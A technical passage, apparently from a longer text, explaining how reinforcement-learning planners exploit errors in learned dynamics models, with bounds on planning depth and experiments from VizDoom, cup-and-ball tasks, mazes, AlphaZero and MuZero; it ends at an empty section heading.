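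As the error grows, the predicted states also stop resembling the training data. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever et al., 2021) explains why this is hard to avoid. Robot data often describe a state with more numbers than it needs, such as both the sine and the cosine of a pole's angle, whose squares must add up to 1. If a model predicts 0.8 and 0.7, the squares add up to 1.13, and no angle matches the prediction. A physics simulator has built-in forces that push such a state back to a possible one, but a learned model does not. Because its training data contain no impossible states, its predictions from such states are essentially arbitrary.

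One remedy is to add noise to the model's inputs during training, so that it learns to predict possible states even from slightly impossible ones. In tests by Lutter and colleagues, one type of model could not solve a ball-catching task without this noise, but too much noise sharply reduced the reward.

Prediction errors usually compound over longer horizons, which also gives a planner more to exploit. Because of the optimizer's curse, the larger these errors are, the more the planner overestimates the value of the plan it chooses.

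### From recorded data to imaginary reward

Planners usually exploit a model's errors in states that its training data does not cover. The program records transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and trains the model to predict the recorded next states with the smallest average error. This training does not correct the model's predictions in states missing from the recordings. The planner then simulates many action sequences in the model and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Some sequences lead to unrecorded states, and if the model wrongly predicts a high reward in one of them, the planner will prefer the sequence that leads there.

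*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with a maze. The model allows the agent to pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps, while the real route takes seven. A planner that favors short routes will choose the false one whenever its search includes it, and the agent will walk into the wall in the real maze.

If the program keeps learning, this failure adds the missing transition to its training data, and the next version of the model can include the wall. The planner may then find a different gap in the model, and the program has to repeat the cycle. In *offline* learning, the program has only a fixed set of recorded data, so it cannot correct the model this way.

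### The monsters that stopped firing

In the best-known case, from *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play VizDoom, a version of the video game Doom for AI research. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across the room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average score above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

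The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained two networks on them. One compressed each screen image into 64 numbers. The other took the current 64 numbers and the action, and predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. Together, the two networks could replace the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, points out that such a replacement can also run faster than many ordinary training environments. The researchers then searched for a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, that survived as long as possible inside the model. This search took place before the agent started acting, whereas the planners in earlier sections search before every move. Like them, it selected whatever the model scored highest.

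In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing during some simulated games. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could move so that it disappeared. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the internal state of the prediction network, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This made it easier to find actions that pushed the network into a state that favoured the agent.

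To make exploitation harder, they increased the randomness of the model's predictions. The network outputs a probability distribution over possible next states, and a *temperature* setting controls how random the samples are. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested each agent in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
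|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, and the best result on the public leaderboard was 820. At the two lowest temperatures, the agents survived almost to the time limit in the model but did no better than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 1.00, the score in the model was 32% higher than in the real game. At 1.15, it was lower than in the real game because the model had become harder, with fireballs that moved unpredictably and agents that sometimes died without any visible cause. Scores in the real game varied widely (the standard deviation at 1.15 was 556), so the exact best temperature is uncertain.

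Someone who chose the temperature by the score inside the model would have picked 0.10, which scored lowest in the real game. Only tests in the real game showed that 1.15 was better.

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, because the network could not switch from predicting that a monster waits to predicting that it shoots. Every policy therefore looked nearly perfect. This is not exploitation in the strict sense, since an agent chosen at random would have been overrated about as much as the one the search selected. Bhamidipaty and colleagues name a robotaxi accident as a serious consequence of acting on incorrect dynamics. The car's software failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it, and the car drove on, dragging the pedestrian. This accident may be closer to the result at 0.10 than to strict exploitation, since a model without the pedestrian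 would misjudge almost any movement of the car, however few plans the software compared.

### Overfitting to the model

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) compares exploitation of model errors to overfitting in ordinary machine learning, where a flexible predictor fits chance patterns in a small dataset and then does badly on new data. In *planner overfitting*, the planner fits its behaviour to errors in the learned model. Both problems get worse with less data and with more predictors or policies to choose from.

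They derive a limit on the harm for a planner that may choose only from a restricted set of policies. The value it loses in the real environment, compared with the best possible policy, is at most

(loss from the restriction) + 2 × (largest error in the model's value for any policy in the set)

The first term is the difference in value between the best policy overall and the best one in the set. Suppose that all policies are allowed and the model's largest error on any policy is 5. The first term is then 0 and the limit is 10. If a smaller set excludes the best policy, raising the first term to 1, but reduces the largest error to 2, the limit falls to 5. The limit can be loose, because the planner may never choose the policy that the model misjudges most.

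To test the effect, Arumugam and colleagues generated random problems with ten states and two actions, where each action could lead to five states. They estimated the transition probabilities from 5, 10, 20 or 50 recordings of random behaviour, each ten steps long, using 1,000 datasets of each size. Five recordings contain 50 transitions, an average of 2.5 for each of the 20 combinations of state and action, so estimates from them contain large errors.

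They then restricted the planner in two ways. One was to plan with a lower discount than the real problem's 0.99, and the other was to plan as if a random action would replace the chosen one with probability ε at each step. Under this second assumption, a plan that depends on a precise sequence of model errors gains less, because a random action is likely to interrupt it. In both tests, intermediate settings gave the smallest losses, and the best setting moved closer to no restriction as the data increased.

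The VizDoom scores follow a similar pattern, with the best result at an intermediate temperature. In both cases, the planner did better in the actual environment when it optimised against a model that had been made less predictable, as long as the randomness did not hide what the agent needed to learn.

### A ball through the bottom of a cup

The VizDoom agent learned from random play, so its training data contained no skilled behaviour. Lutter and colleagues used data that ranged from random movement to expert behaviour. They chose five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid robot stand, and for each recorded 500 episodes at five stages of another agent's training. To isolate the effect of the model, they tuned a planner's settings on the true simulator, then ran the planner with both the simulator and the learned model. The planner had no learned value function,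 so overestimated values could not explain the results.

On four of the five tasks, the learned models worked almost as well as the simulator. On the fifth, the humanoid, no version of the model was good enough to plan with, and the planner found action sequences that made the robot float in midair.

The researchers also compared the reward that the planner predicted with the reward it obtained. The planner rarely overestimated its reward with the true simulator but often did with the learned models, although on four tasks the most common difference was zero. For the humanoid, it overestimated the reward at nearly every time step. Tasks in which two moving bodies touch, such as one in which a robotic finger spins an object, were more prone to exploitation.

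A clear example is a task in which a cup has to catch a ball hanging from it on a string. The planner regularly tried to move the ball into the cup through the bottom. When the researchers ran the model without a planner, it predicted the collisions between ball and cup, but the planner found particular action sequences for which the model predicted no collision.

Compounding error alone would also have affected predictions made without a planner, but these stayed stable and plausible for more than 100 steps in every task except the humanoid. The ball task therefore separates compounding error from exploitation by the planner well. The humanoid's predictions diverged even without a planner, so the floating robot could be the result of both problems.

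Lutter and colleagues used an ensemble of five networks in their standard setup, and they conclude that ensembles were not enough to prevent exploitation.

### Why average prediction error is a poor guide

Researchers usually judge a dynamics model by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and recorded states, but in these experiments it was a poor way to choose between models. Lutter and colleagues trained some models to predict several steps in a row instead of one. The error kept falling as they increased the number of steps, but the reward was highest at three to five steps. For the finger and the ball, the reward dropped when the number became very large. The planner looked 19 to 125 steps ahead, so the models that earned the highest reward were trained to predict far fewer steps than the planner used.

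In the ball task, only a model with coarse time steps earned a high reward, although its error was about ten times that of models with finer steps. The planner can catch the ball without an exact prediction of how it moves after hitting the cup, but it needs a model that never lets the ball pass through the cup. Mean squared error gives no special weight to that requirement. A coarse model also covers the same period with fewer predictions, which may give the planner fewer chances to find an error.

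A simple calculation shows how a rare fault can matter. Suppose a model is perfect except for one transition in 1,000, where the ball passes through the cup. This fault barely changes the average error. For the ball task, the planner simulated 200 plans of 19 steps per decision, or 3,800 transitions. If the fault occurs as often in these as in the data, and independently each time, the chance that at least one plan contains it is

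1 − 0.999³⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

If the model wrongly predicts a catch and this gives a plan the highest predicted reward, the planner chooses that plan. The model's average error describes a typical transition, but the planner's decision depends on the most favourable plan it can find.

In these experiments, reward rose as mean squared error fell during the training of a single model, so the error is still useful for tracking training. It was unreliable for comparing two trained models. Lutter and colleagues cite an earlier study that reached the same conclusion about one-step likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the recorded next state.

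### A task with little exploitation

Exploitation does not always produce a large gap between predicted and actual returns. Spieler and Behnke compared the two for their planner on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which the planner must swing a two-link pendulum upright. They found quite small differences across three training runs with ten episodes each. They suggest that the prediction horizon was probably short enough and that replanning at every step helped compensate for model errors, but they did not test either explanation separately.

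Two other features of the experiment may have contributed. First, the planner searched very little. In this version of the program, it started with five slightly different 15-step plans from a policy network and improved each once. This took 75 model evaluations per decision, compared with 120,000 for another planner in the same comparison. Second, the program collected new data with its planner throughout training, whereas Lutter and colleagues kept their data fixed. The program could therefore correct errors that the planner had exploited earlier.

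The task is also simple in that the planner controls only one joint. Spieler and Behnke write that reward predictions were generally accurate on their other tasks too, but they acknowledge that those models may be less accurate than the one for Acrobot. When they varied the planner's settings on three tasks, a longer horizon or more rounds of optimisation sometimes reduced the score. They suspect that model errors were the cause, particularly when the planner looked further ahead than the model had predicted during training.

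They also studied a planner that uses gradients, which show how a small change in each action would change the predicted reward. On a simple pendulum, the gradients were well behaved in the true simulator but varied much more in the learned model when the horizon was long. A planner can therefore get poor guidance on which actions to change even before it finds an error to exploit.

### Correcting the model with preferences

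Making models larger does not remove the underlying errors. Bhamidipaty and colleagues review recent work on video-generation models, some of which researchers hope to use for planning. According to one study they cite, such models imitate similar cases from their training data instead of learning general physical rules. Another found that even large models violate basic physics, for example by letting objects pass through solid surfaces. A third, based on 67,000 human judgements, found that such violations are widespread and easy for people to recognise. These results concern only the videos, so they show that a planner would have errors to exploit, but not how often it would find them or how much reward it would lose.

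Because people notice these errors easily, Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose correcting the model with human judgement. A person sees two predicted transitions and chooses the more realistic one. The question has to be about realism because someone asked which maze route is better might choose the one through the wall, which is shorter, and training on that answer would reinforce the error.

The dynamics model itself supplies the score for each transition. If it assigns probability a to one outcome and b to another, the method treats

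a / (a + b)

as the probability that a person would prefer the first. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 to the agent stopping at the wall and 0.6 to its passing through. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first outcome is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. When the person does prefer it, training changes the model to raise this figure. For longer sequences, the method multiplies the probabilities of the individual steps, but in the experiments each comparison covered a single step.

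Each preference carries little information because it only ranks two outcomes. In two of four small puzzle games, models trained from scratch on a million preferences were about as accurate as models trained on 1,000 real transitions, and in the other two they were more accurate. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and collects preferences mainly for situations in which several networks disagree.

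In one test, maze models were trained on 500 transitions per network and then corrected with 1,600 preferences. The test compared RENEW with a version that chose its questions at random.

| Maze size | Correct transitions before | After random questions | After RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

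Choosing the questions also helped preserve what the model had already learned. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 preferences from random questions raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while the same number from RENEW reduced it to 0.026.

The preferences in these experiments came from a program that knew the true dynamics, not from people. It always preferred the prediction closer to the truth, even if both were wrong in ways that a person might find hard to compare. The games were also small. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose testing noisy human answers and more complex environments next.

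The repair experiments measured prediction accuracy and the model's uncertainty, not the results of planning. In the largest maze, the model still got about 5% of transitions wrong after the correction. A single false opening in a wall can be enough to mislead a planner that looks for the shortest route.

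## How far ahead to plan with an imperfect model

Spieler and Behnke found that looking further ahead sometimes lowered their planner's reward, and they suspected that model errors were the cause. Each extra step of simulation makes a plan's score depend less on the value function and more on the model. The best planning depth therefore depends on which of the two is less accurate.

### Exact model, flawed value function

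Let the model be exact and the value function be wrong by at most ε in any state. A planner that looks one step ahead can underrate the best action by γε and overrate another by γε, so it may choose an action that is worse by up to 2γε. If it makes such a mistake at every step, its total discounted loss is at most

2γε / (1 − γ)

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, credit this bound to a 1994 paper by Singh and Yee. If the planner looks h steps ahead, the first h rewards are exact and the value error has a weight of only γʰ. The limit becomes

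2γʰε / (1 − γ)

This also follows from a result in *Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Planning h steps ahead with a value function is equivalent to applying h − 1 exact backups to it and then planning one step ahead with the result. Each backup multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the limit falls from 18 at one step to 7 at ten steps. With γ = 0.99, it falls only from 198 to 181 over those ten steps, and reaches 73 at 100 steps.

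Sikchi and colleagues give a smaller limit, with 1 − γʰ in the denominator instead of 1 − γ. This is correct for a planner that carries out all h steps of a plan before replanning, because it makes only one choice every h steps. A planner that replans after every step can make a new mistake each time, and in the worst case its losses add up to the larger limit. The threefold reduction that Lin and colleagues' bounds give for a three-step planner depends on the smaller limit. If that planner replans after every step, its guarantee at γ = 0.99 improves only from 198ε to 194ε.

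Board games usually have no discount, so γʰ stays at 1, but deeper search can still help. For tasks that last T steps, *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) bounds the loss by (2T/h)ε, where ε is now the error that each value update adds. When each update looks h steps ahead, fewer successive updates are needed to cover the task, so fewer errors accumulate. In a 100-step task, the bound falls from 200ε with one-step updates to 20ε with ten-step updates.

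A planner without a value function in effect assigns a value of 0 to every final state, so ε is as large as the highest true value. Sikchi and colleagues tested this on a simulated toy car that earned reward for driving in a circle at a set speed. The planner learned to drift safely with a value function but not without one, because the benefits of drifting came after its plans ended.

### Flawed model

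The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits how much a wrong model can change the value of a policy. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to wrong next states, for any state and action. If an action always keeps a robot upright but the model gives it a 1% chance of falling, δ is at least 0.01. Let the rewards be known and lie between 0 and 1. After t steps, at most tδ of the probability is in the wrong place, so the predicted reward at that step is wrong by at most tδ. Adding up the discounted errors gives

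γδ / (1 − γ)²

The *effective planning horizon* is H = 1/(1 − γ), the sum of the discount weights of all future rewards. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. In terms of H, the limit is δH(H − 1), which grows roughly with the square of the horizon.

For long horizons, however, tδ eventually exceeds 1, and more than all of the probability cannot be in the wrong place. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid this by noting that at least (1 − δ)ᵗ of the probability is still right after t steps. Their limit is

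1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

The table compares the two for δ = 0.01. The effective horizon is also the highest value that any policy can have.

| Discount γ | Effective horizon | Original limit on the value error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

No general limit on value error can be lower than Lobel and Parr's. In their example, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model includes a 1% chance per step of moving to a state that gives no reward. At γ = 0.99, the first state's true value is 100, but its value under the model is about 50.

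These figures are for one fixed policy. A planner that chooses among many policies can lose up to twice the value error, as in the limit on planner overfitting. For a model error of 1% and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 99.5 out of a possible 100, so the bound is almost no guarantee.

### Where the two errors balance

With both kinds of error, extra depth has a cost and a benefit. Sikchi and colleagues' theorem implies that the score of an h-step plan is wrong by at most

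δ × (sum of tγᵗ for t from 0 to h − 1, plus hγʰV) + γʰε

where V is the highest value that the value function can give. The first part comes from the model, which can predict the wrong rewards along the way and the wrong final state. The γʰε comes from the value function. For γ = 0.9, δ = 0.01, ε = 1 and V = 5, the errors are:

| Steps ahead | Error from the model | Error from the value function | Total |
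|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.900 | 0.945 |
| 5 | 0.221 | 0.590 | 0.811 |
| 11 | 0.445 | 0.314 | 0.759 |
| 20 | 0.669 | 0.122 | 0.791 |
| 40 | 0.857 | 0.015 | 0.872 |

The total is lowest at 11 and 12 steps, but an intermediate depth is not always best. If V were 10, the largest value a state can have here, the total would fall steadily towards 0.9 and the longest plan would be best. If V were 10 and ε were only 0.5, the total would rise from the start and one step would be best.

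V matters because a wrong prediction of the final state does more harm when states differ greatly in value. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a bound for a one-step planner in which the term for errors in the predicted next state is proportional to the difference between the highest and lowest possible values.

Sikchi and colleagues conclude that looking several steps ahead is useful when value errors are larger than model errors, which they expect when data are limited. To test this, they added a planner with a learned model to value functions that two existing algorithms had learned from fixed recordings of simulated robots. Average scores rose by 16% for one algorithm and 29% for the other. The gains ranged from 76% for a one-legged robot to less than 1% for some recordings of a two-legged runner. The planner also stayed close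 to the recorded actions and lowered the scores of plans on which several networks disagreed, so looking further ahead may not explain the whole improvement.

### Short horizons when data are scarce

A planner can also shorten its horizon by using a lower discount than the task's own. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show that this can improve decisions even when computing time is unlimited. They assume that the program estimates its model from n samples of every action in every state. If the task's effective horizon is H₀ and the planner uses a shorter horizon H, the loss is, with high probability, at most

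(H₀ − H) + 2cH²

for rewards between 0 and 1. H₀ − H is the cost of neglecting later rewards, and 2cH² is the cost of errors in the model. The factor c shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It also grows slightly with H, but if one ignores that, the limit is lowest at H = 1/(4c). With c = 0.01 and a task horizon of 100 steps, this is 25 steps.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a shorter planning horizon helps by limiting overfitting to the model. When the discount factor γ is 0, the planner considers only the immediate reward, so it chooses the same policy whatever the model predicts about next states. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some model. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies can be optimal if γ is high enough.

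They experimented with 1,000 random problems of the kind that Arumugam and colleagues later used, with at most 50 recordings per dataset. The best planning discount averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of two or three steps instead of 100. It rose with the amount of data in almost every problem. Fifty recordings contain about 25 samples per state and action, for which the formula would give a discount of 0, so it is too cautious. Arumugam and colleagues calculated that it gives the full horizon only above about 900,000 samples per state and action.

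Short horizons probably work better on the random problems because each action leads to one of five states at random, so the effect of a decision fades quickly. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, studied planners with accurate models and found that how much a planner loses by using a short horizon depends on the structure of the task's rewards and transitions. A maze whose only reward is at the exit would need a much longer horizon than these problems.

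Jiang and colleagues also found the pattern in tree search with an exact simulator. They ran UCT on RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover searches for valuable rocks, with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs per decision. An intermediate depth limit always earned the most reward, and the best limit increased with the number of runs. The errors here came from estimating each move's value from a small sample of possible futures.

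To choose the discount, Jiang and colleagues divided the data into three parts, planned with a model fitted to two of them, and evaluated the policy in a model fitted to the third. The resulting loss was close to that of the best fixed discount across dataset sizes. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) varies the horizon from state to state. Its program learns how much model error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where the model is reliable, which made learning more efficient in the paper's experiments.

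### Two models that rank policies in opposite order

A large error in a model's values does no harm if the best policy still has the highest score. For example, a model that gave every policy exactly half its true value would still rank them correctly, so it would never mislead a planner. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore calls two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. One of the two can be the real environment.

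The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains a small region, meaning a policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. In such a set, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

To see why, imagine each policy as a point on a map whose coordinates are its action probabilities. Each model assigns every point a height, the policy's value under that model. If the two models' steepest uphill directions differ at any point in the region, some small step from there goes up in one model and down in the other, so the models rank the policies at its two ends in opposite order. To avoid this, the uphill directions must agree throughout the region. The paper proves that the two models then rank all policies identically, even outside the region, because a policy's value is a ratio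 of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and such functions cannot match in one region and diverge elsewhere.

The problem remains even if we consider only good policies. The policies whose value is within a fixed margin of the best still contain such a region, however small the margin, and so do the policies that choose one action in each state with, say, at least 99% probability. The same proof covers two reward functions in one environment, where the reversal is called reward hacking.

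The theorem does not apply to a finite list of policies, such as the fixed action sequences that a tree search compares. Two models can rank a finite list identically, but the paper found no general condition that guarantees they will.

### The safe horizon

The reversal in the theorem may be too small to matter, so the paper adds a tolerance τ. Two models are τ-exploitable if they rank two policies in opposite orders and the policies' values differ by more than τ in both models.

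The simulation lemma limits how large such a disagreement can be. Suppose that policy A beats policy B by more than τ in one model, and B beats A by more than τ in the other. The two models' values for A and for B must then differ by more than 2τ in total, so they differ by more than τ for at least one of the policies. If Lobel and Parr's limit on the value error is τ or less, this is impossible. Solving for the effective horizon gives the *safe horizon*

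H = [(1 + τ) + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/δ)] / 2

Up to this horizon, no pair of policies can be in opposite order by more than τ. For a per-step error δ of 0.01 and a tolerance τ of 1, which is the highest reward for a single step, the formula gives

H = [2 + √(0 + 400)] / 2 = 11 steps

or a discount of about 0.91. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep H below √(τ/δ), which gives 10 steps. The square root makes long horizons expensive. A safe horizon of about 100 steps at the same tolerance requires an error of 0.0001, a hundred times smaller.

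The formula is exact in the worst case. The paper's example has one state that gives a reward of 1 per step and another that gives no reward and cannot be left. In the first state, one action is safe and the other has a 1% chance of leading to the second state, but the model mixes up the two actions. At a horizon of 11 steps, a planner using this model chooses the risky action and predicts a total reward of 11 but gets 10, a loss equal to the tolerance of 1.

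Most models are not this unlucky. The paper compares pairs of models for a task with three states at γ = 0.9, where no policy can be worth more than 10:

| Per-step error δ | Largest actual reversal | Largest reversal the exact formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The pair with the largest per-step error δ has a much smaller reversal than the pair below it, so δ predicts actual harm poorly in these examples.

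Because δ is the largest error for any state and action, a single bad transition can determine the safe horizon. If a maze model assigns probability 1 to the agent walking through one wall, δ is 1 even if every other prediction is perfect, and the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is two steps. The guarantee is therefore of little use for the corrected maze models that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested, because those models still got some transitions wrong.

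The results also assume a finite number of states and actions, so they do not directly cover robots with continuous positions and forces. They do not show how often an optimiser finds a reversal either. In the pair with δ = 0.81, the models disagree about small changes to a policy only if the policy chooses one of its two actions less than about 30% of the time. A planner that settles on a policy outside that range may never be affected. The VizDoom agent and the ball-catching planner found their models' errors, but the theorem does not predict which planners will.

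## What search adds in AlphaZero and MuZero

The bounds on planning depth treat the model and the value function as fixed. In AlphaZero and MuZero, however, search also produces the network's training data. Search can therefore correct an error in the value function during a single decision, by looking further ahead, or over many games, by changing the value function.

### The AlphaZero training loop

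AlphaZero alternates between self-play and training. In self-play, it plays complete games against itself and runs a search before every move. In training, the network's policy prior learns to predict the share of search visits each move received in those games, and its value estimate learns to predict the final result. The updated network then guides the search in the next round of games.

The first target is useful because the search usually chooses better than the prior. In the small tree with moves A and B, the network gave the right move, A, a prior of 40%, but the search gave it eight of 13 visits, or 62%. Training therefore raises the prior for A towards 62%, and the next search starts from the raised prior. Researchers call this step *policy improvement*.

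The second target corrects overrated positions. Suppose the network gives a position a 0.7 chance of winning, but the program wins only 30 of the 100 self-play games that pass through it. Training reduces the average squared difference between the estimate and the result, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. That average is 0.37 for an estimate of 0.7 and reaches its minimum of 0.21 at an estimate of 0.3, so the estimate moves down to 0.3. Unlike the target in Q-learning, this target doesn't include the network's own estimates, so an inflated value cannot pass from one training target into the next.

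Self-play also tends to test the positions that most need correcting, because search visits overrated positions often and the program then steers games towards them, which leads to losses. Underrated positions, however, get few visits and may go untested for a long time. AlphaZero reduces this problem by adding random noise to the priors at the root and choosing some early moves at random, in proportion to their visit counts.

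### Where self-play leaves errors

The final results come from games in which the same program plays both sides, and both sides can overlook the same move. In the small tree, the planner's chance of winning after B is 0.8, unless the opponent answers with b2, which cuts it to 0.3. If b2 has such a low prior that the program plays it in only one game out of 50, the planner wins 79% of the time after B. The value estimate then settles near 0.79, although B is worth 0.3 against a good opponent.

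If a position never occurs in self-play, the network has no results to learn from for that position. It still scores the position based on similar ones it has seen, and the search uses that score when the position is a leaf. KataGo's losses to a program trained to beat it suggest that such positions matter when an opponent seeks them out.

What the network learns by imitating the search may not carry over to unfamiliar positions either. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, tested this with small AlphaZero programs for Go and Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. They added a rule-based module that recognises urgent threats and changes the priors at the root of the search. The soft version raises the priors of tactical moves, and the strict version allows only forced moves. They could switch the module on or off separately for training and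 evaluation.

All the networks for a game started from the same random weights and trained for 40 rounds. The table gives the share of forced defensive moves that the programs found with a search of 32 visits.

| Module during training | Module during evaluation | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Soft | Off | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Strict | Off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| Strict | On | 100% | 99.6% |

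The networks learned part of the behaviour, but most of it disappeared when the module was removed. The near-perfect scores in the bottom row are almost guaranteed, because the strict module leaves the search little choice. In a separate test, training with the strict module raised the share of correct defences by 17.3 percentage points on patterns like those in training, but by only 1.3 points on new shapes. The programs were very weak after a short training run, so longer training might transfer more. The module also supplies outside knowledge, which the network may learn differently from the results of ordinary search.

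### Restarting games from misjudged positions

A program can also begin self-play games from positions that it has misjudged, instead of always from the empty board. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure how badly the program misjudged a position after the game ends. They average the squared difference between the search's value for each chosen move and the final result, from that position to the end of the game. Suppose a player loses, a result of −1, after the search valued the last four moves at +0.6, +0.4, −0.5 and −1. The squared differences are 2.56, 1.96, 0.25 and 0, and their average is 1.19. They call this average *regret*, though it is different from the value a planner loses by choosing a worse option.

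Most positions have almost no regret, which makes it hard to train a network to predict regret exactly. Tsai and colleagues instead trained a network to rank positions by regret. After each game, the network picks the position it ranks as most misjudged, from those reached in the game and those that appeared only in the search trees. The program keeps 100 such positions and starts half of its games from one of them, favouring the most misjudged.

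This method was compared with ordinary AlphaZero training on three games, including Hex, in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. The middle columns show results against existing programs, including KataGo for Go.

| Game | Elo gain over AlphaZero | AlphaZero's win rate against existing programs | Win rate with restarts | Average regret on joining the list | Average regret on leaving it |
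|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 9×9 | 76 | 45.5% | 53.6% | 0.655 | 0.296 |
| Othello, 10×10 | 70 | 51.7% | 57.8% | 0.828 | 0.638 |
| Hex, 11×11 | 84 | 83.6% | 91.1% | 0.848 | 0.657 |

The average gain of 77 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 61% against ordinary AlphaZero. The fall in regret is weaker evidence because of the optimizer's curse. The program selects positions with unusually high regret, and the outcome of one game is noisy, so a selected position tends to have lower regret next time even if the network has learned nothing.

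Individual positions give clearer evidence of learning. In one 9×9 Go position, White could win only by creating a *seki*, a standoff in which neither player can capture the other's stones. The program's win rate from this position against an AlphaZero opponent rose from 47% to over 90% within a few rounds. It also rose from 47% to 85% in another position with the same structure.

Tsai and colleagues then continued training a larger 9×9 Go network that already won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of similar size. After 40 more rounds, the win rate was 70.2% with ordinary self-play, 69.2% with an older method that restarts from randomly chosen past positions, and 78.2% with restarts from misjudged positions. The margins of error were about 2.5 points. Ordinary self-play had almost stopped producing improvement, although the network still had mistakes it could correct.

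The experiments used small boards and, in the first comparison, networks with three blocks of layers instead of AlphaZero's 20. In a preliminary test with MuZero on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, restarts raised the score from 3,704 to 5,166. Both scores are far below the 243,401 that MuZero reached after much more training. The method finds mistakes only in positions that the program plays or searches, so it can miss those in a line with a prior near zero. KataGo already starts some self-play games from altered positions, but this did not protect it from the opponent trained to beat it.

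### MuZero's hidden states

MuZero replaces the rules of the game with a learned model that works on a *hidden state*, an internal summary of the situation. One part of the network computes the hidden state from the current screen or board. A second predicts the reward and next hidden state after an action, and a third predicts the policy and value from any hidden state.

To train these parts together, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game and feeds the actions it took into the model, one at a time, for five steps. At each step, it trains the predicted reward to match the real reward and the predicted policy to match the visit shares from the search at that point. In board games, it trains the predicted value to match the final result. In Atari games, the value target is ten real rewards plus the search's value estimate ten steps later. With a discount of 0.997, that estimate has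 a weight of 0.97, so errors in the value estimates can feed back into training, which cannot happen in board games.

MuZero's training never compares the model's hidden state with the real state, so the model can ignore anything that doesn't affect its predictions of reward, value and policy, such as the background colour in a video game. But training corrects the model only on action sequences that occur in its data.

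Christopher Grimm and colleagues introduced a principle in 2020 that makes it possible to say precisely what such a model gets right. For a policy π and a value function v, a model gives each state an updated value, which is the average over π's actions of

r + γv(s′)

where r is the reward and s′ the next state that the model predicts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines two models as *value-equivalent*, for a given set of policies and value functions, if these updates agree in every state for every pair from the two sets. The models can disagree about everything else.

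Whether a model is value-equivalent to the real environment depends on which policies are considered. For example, suppose a room has two doors. The right door leads to a state worth 1, and the left door leads to a pit worth −10. A model is correct about the right door but predicts a treasure worth 10 behind the left one. For a policy that never opens the left door, the model is value-equivalent to the real room. For a policy that opens it 10% of the time, with no discount, the true value is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, but the model gives 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. A planner that uses this model to compare the two doors will choose the left one.

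He, Moerland and colleagues explain in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) that a model is good enough for optimal planning if its long-run values are correct for every deterministic policy. They add that a simplified form of MuZero's training loss gives an upper bound on the error in these values. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes, however, that MuZero's data come from a particular behavior policy. A small training loss therefore gives little assurance that the model is accurate for policies that act very differently, which a planner has to evaluate to find a better one.

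### How much more search helps

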